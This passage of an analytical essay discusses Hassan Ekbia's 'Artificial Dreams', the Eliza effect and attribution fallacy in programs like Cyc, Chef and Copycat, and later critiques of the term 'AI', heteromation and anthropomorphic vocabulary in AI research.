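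His other two reasons imply different degrees of blame. A researcher who is protecting an investment may know about the gap and keep quiet, but one who has fallen for the effect doesn't see it. Lenat and Guha are hard to place. Copeland quotes their prediction of "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge" early in the 21st century, but he also reports that they gave the project only a 50 to 60% chance of success. By publishing those odds, they were open about the risk of failure, though they may still have overestimated what the program already knew.

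Journalists deserve some of the blame too. Stanford Magazine reported Pratt's doubts fairly, but it also wrote about Cyc's "schooling" and "tutors" and said that Cyc "lives and learns" at the company's headquarters. Readers who never saw a technical paper would have learned about Cyc in these terms.

Hofstadter called the Eliza effect ineradicable, and Ekbia writes that it can contaminate the mind of even a critical reader. If so, he can't reasonably expect researchers to stop it "dead in its tracks", but he can expect them to print the program's real input and some of its failures, so that a suspicious reader at least has something to check.

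Ekbia sometimes chose old or minor systems because they show most plainly how easily people fall for the Eliza effect. That choice suits a study of human gullibility, but it provides weaker evidence against AI as a field, because a critic who looks for programs that reveal an illusion will find many of them.

### Copycat's "satisfaction"

Copycat is the obvious test of Ekbia's stated aim "not to advocate certain AI approaches while debunking others". He thanks several members of Hofstadter's group in his preface for their discussions, and he dedicated the book to "Doug and Mahin", his supervisor and his wife.

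Copycat does have an advantage over Chef. The attribution fallacy depends on a difference between the situation readers imagine and the one in the program, and with strings of letters the two hardly differ. The *iijjkk* that Copycat works on is much the same as the *iijjkk* on the page. Ekbia could therefore treat Copycat more gently on this point without favouritism.

One of Ekbia's figure captions reads, "Copycat evaluates its satisfaction by using 'temperature'". Temperature here is a number that falls as the groupings and links the program has found fit together better. At high temperatures the program makes more random choices. Ekbia puts quotation marks around "temperature" but not around "satisfaction". He is more careful in a caption about Aaron, a painting program from outside Hofstadter's group, where he puts "meaningful" in quotation marks.

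By his own argument, Ekbia should have been more cautious in using the mental term "satisfaction" for his supervisor's program. One could defend the term because a low temperature makes Copycat more likely to settle on an answer, as a satisfied person would. But Hammond could defend Chef's vocabulary in the same way, since Chef also changed its plan when the broccoli became "soggy". A caption is only slight evidence of bias, though, and Ekbia did call Copycat's creativity minute.

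### Programs that deal with the real world

The narrow attribution fallacy is much less common with current AI agents because many of them do deal with real-world situations. The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

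Chef never had to produce a dish that anyone would eat, whereas these agents have to produce work that a client could use. An observer who believes that such an agent is working on a real project is right. People can still easily overestimate how reliably the agent works, since it fails on more than half of the projects, but the index measures the size of that mistake.

The Generalized Eliza Effect has lasted better, and its source has partly changed. With Chef, most of the misleading imagery came from the names of symbols and from articles about the program. A chatbot produces such imagery itself, because its developers trained it on human writing, in which people often mention their beliefs and feelings. Eliza already did this on a small scale when it told its user that it was sorry to hear she was depressed.

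Researchers still borrow psychological terms. *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2025) mentions "attention", "memory", "hallucination" and "chain-of-thought reasoning". McDermott's renaming test works well on "attention", which in a language model is a calculation of how much weight to give each earlier piece of text when processing the current one. The calculation would work just as well if it were called "weighted averaging", and fewer people would take it for a mental faculty. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender extends the complaint to the name of the field, arguing that people use the term as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, when it does not.

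### When a program "believes" something

An agent that completes a client's project may or may not understand it. Daniel Dennett offered a way to decide when words like "understand" are justified. His "intentional stance" is the practice of explaining behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to an agent. Ferrario and colleagues read Dennett as treating these beliefs and desires as a useful fiction. On their reading, ascribing them does not commit anyone to the existence of inner mental objects, and it is justified for any agent, including an AI system, if doing so reliably explains much of its behaviour.

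Chess shows the appeal of this view. Kasparov could not have followed Deep Blue's calculations, but he could expect it to protect its king because it "wanted" to win. The word was useful because it helped him predict the next move.

Dennett's test makes Ekbia's complaint more precise. "Cyc knows that people can starve" leads a listener to predict that Cyc will say people die without food, and Pratt found that it didn't. "Eliza understands that she is unhappy" leads a listener to expect that Eliza has some grasp of what unhappiness is, and a few odd questions would show that it has none. In each case the mental word is misleading because the predictions it prompts are wrong. A current language model that explains a contract, finds the clause that matters and revises it correctly when the facts change passes many more of these tests, so "it understands the contract" may be the most useful short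 description of what it can do.

Searle would reply that no amount of successful behaviour gives a system's symbols meaning. Dennett's view requires nothing beyond that behaviour, so it sets Searle's objection aside rather than refuting it. It also justifies some words better than others. We use "believes" and "wants" mainly to predict action, but a person who hears that a chatbot is sorry wants to know whether it feels anything, and good predictions may not settle that. Predictive success also doesn't explain how a system works, which was the problem with Centaur too.

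Ferrario and colleagues worry more about how people slide from one use of these words to another. Users begin by talking as if a system had some ability, then act as if it did, and finally believe it does. Conversation speeds this up. After one correct answer, a user may think that the system "understood" that ants and termites are not closely related. After a few more, the user may think it understood this "like an entomologist". The user has now given the chatbot a social role and may trust it accordingly.

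People make the same mistake about each other. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a popular entomology teacher who plays the clarinet and has to teach a course on music history. He knows little about the subject, but his confidence and musical reputation persuade his students that he is an expert.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds had suggested thinking of chatbots as playing roles, partly to counter anthropomorphism. Ferrario and colleagues disagree, arguing that role-play is what draws users in. They recommend that designers be more open about a system's abilities and deliberately add some friction to its use.

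They support this mainly with philosophical argument, and one step is doubtful. They count an attribution as unwarranted if the system's technical function, predicting the next piece of text, does not support it. But we can't determine what a system can do from that function alone, since a model may need a good deal of entomology to predict an entomologist's next sentence. Asking it further questions about insects would be a better test of its expertise, though even answering them all correctly would not show that it had ever seen a termite.

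## How the book was reviewed and used

Ekbia hoped AI researchers would listen to a critic who understood their code. But the two reviews that Cambridge University Press quotes on its page for the book appeared in publications for librarians and psychologists. C. Tappert of Pace University reviewed it for CHOICE, which helps academic librarians decide what to buy. Tappert found the book "interesting, entertaining", considered its taxonomy and history of views of AI a major contribution, and highly recommended it.

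Michael Palij of New York University reviewed "Artificial Dreams" in March 2009 for PsycCRITIQUES, the American Psychological Association's journal of book reviews. He praised its clear style, wide coverage and extensive references. He expected lay readers and researchers outside AI to enjoy it, and thought it would interest cognitive psychologists who had not kept up with the field.

Both reviewers valued the book as a survey. In the passages the publisher chose, neither takes a position on whether tension between the three practices divides AI. Publishers quote reviews to sell books, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that the reviewers had none. Two reviews are also too few to show how any discipline received the book.

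Palij recommended the book again on a mailing list, when writing about "The Coming Superbrain", a New York Times article of May 2009. The article discussed whether machines would surpass human intelligence, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted. For a fuller treatment, Palij suggested the third chapter, in which Ekbia graphs the growth of computing power but doubts several of Kurzweil's points. He added that "one could do much worse than to read this at the beach".

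By 2026 the publisher had counted 46 works that cite the book, or two to three a year. Such counts tend to leave out citations in books and reports, and they include passing mentions along with serious uses. Provo's essay on Wikidata made serious use of the book, though the phrase it took up, "Boolean dream", was Hofstadter's. Ekbia's own term, "attribution fallacy", may have lost out to the catchier "Eliza effect", which critics such as Bender still use.

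### From minds to labour

Ekbia returned to the history of the field in *Fifty years of research in artificial intelligence* (2010), a 42-page article in the Annual Review of Information Science and Technology. By then he had also been writing about organizations for several years. The bibliography of his 2008 book lists two papers on knowledge management, which is how firms collect and share what their employees know. He wrote one with Rob Kling about power and the other with Noriko Hara about incentives. His later work therefore partly continued this earlier research.

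In 2014 Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, an anthropologist who studies technology, published an article on "heteromation", their term for drawing economic value from unpaid or low-paid human labour in computer networks. They expanded the article into a book, *Heteromation and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism*, in 2017. They consider heteromation the third stage in the division of labour between people and machines. In automation, a machine takes over a task, and in augmentation it helps a person do it. In heteromation, people do critical tasks for the system, often as its users, and a company profits.

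CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to check that a visitor is human, fit this definition well. A visitor might have to pick out the traffic lights in a set of photographs. The puzzle keeps out spam programs and lets the visitor see the page, but the answers are also valuable to whoever collects them. Bender describes how Google has used such answers, which visitors supplied without pay, to train software that reads printed text or processes images for self-driving cars.

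In 2008 Ekbia compared what a program did with what its builders' words implied. His later criticism of heteromation was about who did the work and who got the money, so it may apply even to a system that does everything its makers claim. Better technology can resolve the first criticism by making a machine as intelligent as it seems, but it resolves the second only if the machine also needs fewer people. Ekbia and Nardi evidently did not expect the need for people to disappear soon, since they subtitled a 2019 article "Why Human Labor Still Matters".

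The two criticisms overlap when hidden workers make a machine look more capable than it is. According to Bender, workers in India handled Amazon's "just walk out" system, which let customers leave a shop without stopping at a till. Eliza's users had imagined an understanding that did not exist, whereas Amazon's customers could reasonably believe that something had recognized their groceries but might not have guessed that it was a person. McDermott's renaming test would not expose this mistake, because the names of the program's parts did not cause it.

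Heteromation is harder to identify when people get something in return. On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, users rate answers without pay but can try leading models. Bender counts this as uncompensated labour, though a user might consider it a fair exchange. She also discusses Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion by late 2025, which finds doctors, lawyers and physicists to produce training data for AI developers. A doctor can turn down such work more easily than someone in an economic crisis who labels images for very low wages. Ekbia and Nardi need a standard of fair payment, which the 2008 book did not need, to decide which of these people a company is exploiting.

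Ekbia has since moved into policy. In 2022 he became director of the Autonomous Systems Policy Institute at Syracuse University. He also founded the Academic Alliance for AI Policy, a group of scholars and journalists that advises policymakers and the public. He complains that "AI" has become an umbrella term for related technologies that companies sell to the public as snake oil. In his view, the resulting confusion leads to bad policies, which cause more confusion.

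This resembles the cycle in *Artificial Dreams*, which mainly involved researchers, but the new one also involves governments, businesses, courts and the media. Ekbia now sees the fever about AI as an expression of wider economic, political and environmental crises, which he doesn't think AI caused. "Snake oil" is too strong a term, though, for technologies that he also credits with helping people tackle medical problems.

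### Does "AI" refer to anything?

Two critiques from 2026 concentrate on the umbrella term. Neither discusses Ekbia, so their similarities to his work are not evidence of his influence.

The first is by Bender, who lists some of the programs people call AI, including ones that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate or match photographs of faces. She argues that the shared name makes these separate, purpose-built systems look like a single technology that can learn anything, and lets companies use the fluency of chatbots to sell unrelated products. Her point holds for a chess program and a face matcher, but it is less true of language models. One such model can now translate a letter, write a program and describe a photograph, so the impression of a single flexible system no longer comes only from the name.

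Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, divide the problem into three. "AI" is referentially indeterminate because speakers use it for a method, a product, a data centre or an imagined future machine, and switch between them without saying so. It is conceptually indeterminate because no agreed set of conditions determines what counts as AI. It is ontologically indeterminate because the things people call AI may have no common nature. These problems can occur separately. For example, everyone could agree to define AI as software that learns from data and still group together programs with little else in common.

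Luccioni and LaCroix's best example concerns the climate. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2026 that the world would use much more fossil fuel over the next four or five years, but that anyone who wanted a sustainable future should "lean into AI". They reply that the programs most useful for climate modelling and materials science are mainly small predictive ones, while large language models are driving the construction of data centres. If they are right, Huang was using the benefits of small predictive programs to justify burning more fossil fuel for large language models.

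This differs from Ekbia's attribution fallacy, in which people misjudge what a program is dealing with. Someone could know exactly what a climate model and a chatbot each do and still accept Huang's argument, because it uses "AI" for both and they may not notice the switch between them.

Luccioni and LaCroix come closer to Ekbia when they discuss "glosslighting", a term LaCroix and colleagues had proposed earlier. AI researchers are glosslighting when they give an ordinary psychological word a narrow technical meaning, benefit from its usual associations, and deny that they meant to attribute the human ability to the machine. Like Ekbia, Luccioni and LaCroix are criticizing AI's discursive practice. But Ekbia thought that researchers partly fell for the Eliza effect themselves, while the idea of glosslighting puts more emphasis on their ability to deny what their words suggest. The two accounts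 describe somewhat different people, because a researcher who sincerely believes that a program understands has nothing to deny.

### A divided field or an empty name?

Ekbia also presents AI as unsettled in his prologue, where he writes that people have "constantly contended, negotiated, and redefined" the enterprise's goal and character. But he never concludes that there is no such enterprise. In his epilogue, he calls AI "a scientific and technical field" and says he wants to contribute to it rather than refute it.

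The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Bender also accepts that "AI" names a research field, with its own conferences and journals. She denies that it names a coherent set of technologies. Both can be true, since medicine is a field even though vaccines, surgery and psychotherapy have no technology in common. GPS and Cog likewise belong to one history, although they share hardly any machinery.

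Bender also examines the combination of building and explaining that is central to Ekbia's argument. She draws on the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues, who use the word "makeism" for the beliefs that people can recreate cognition on a computer and that they could explain it if they did. Some makeists also believe that people can't explain cognition without recreating it. Van Rooij and colleagues reject makeism but want to keep computation as a tool for studying the mind. For example, without building an artificial mind, a psychologist can ask whether a computer could in principle carry out the process that a theory proposes. If none could, the theory is probably wrong.

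This is more precise than Ekbia's claim that engineering and science have clashing principles, because it traces the trouble to one assumption, that people can explain whatever they can build. Language models are a good reason to reject that assumption, because their developers can't explain much of what the models do. Bender, by contrast, suspects when developers talk of mysterious abilities that the abilities themselves may be doubtful, since the evidence for them comes from performance on limited tests. Her suspicion is less convincing now that such systems produce working software and computer-checked proofs, but people can use a proof without knowing how the model found it.

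The critics also disagree about whom to blame. In 2008 Ekbia wrote mostly about researchers caught between the demands of science and engineering. Bender describes AI as an ideology and as a means of hiding labour, avoiding responsibility and centralizing power. Ekbia's work on heteromation brought him much closer to her position.

Luccioni and LaCroix put most of the blame on companies. They describe public fear of AI as an inverted moral panic. In an ordinary moral panic, politicians and journalists exaggerate the threat from a group of outsiders, such as a youth subculture. With AI, they argue, industry leaders spread the alarm because it makes their products seem powerful and distracts from present harms, such as pollution and surveillance. This may explain some corporate statements, although a warning that helps a company's sales can still be correct. They also mention open letters calling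 for a pause or halt to AI development, some signed by thousands of researchers and policymakers, many of whom had no product to advertise.

Luccioni and LaCroix make their strongest claim about regulation, arguing that any policy meant to govern "AI" will necessarily fail if the term has no unified referent. They point out that South Korea and Kazakhstan define AI by its imitation of human mental functions, while the European Union and the United States emphasize autonomy. Inconsistent definitions do make laws harder to enforce, but a law can define its terms for its own purposes. As of August 2026, the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and Luccioni and LaCroix themselves say this led OpenAI and Anthropic to introduce watermarks. The rule seems to have worked because it required companies to do something specific, even though it belongs to a law about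 AI in general.

Luccioni and LaCroix's practical advice, that people should name the system they are talking about, is sounder. A large language model and a small program built with the XGBoost algorithm, for instance, can both help detect breast cancer, but they differ enormously in cost and environmental impact. The advice resembles Ekbia's wish that researchers would be more open about how simple their models are.

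The same advice applies to their evidence that AI may not make workers more productive. They cite a trial in which software developers expected AI coding tools to make them 24% faster but took 19% longer when they used the tools. The trial tested experienced open-source developers using the tools of early 2025, so it can't show whether the much more capable coding agents of late 2026 also slow people down.
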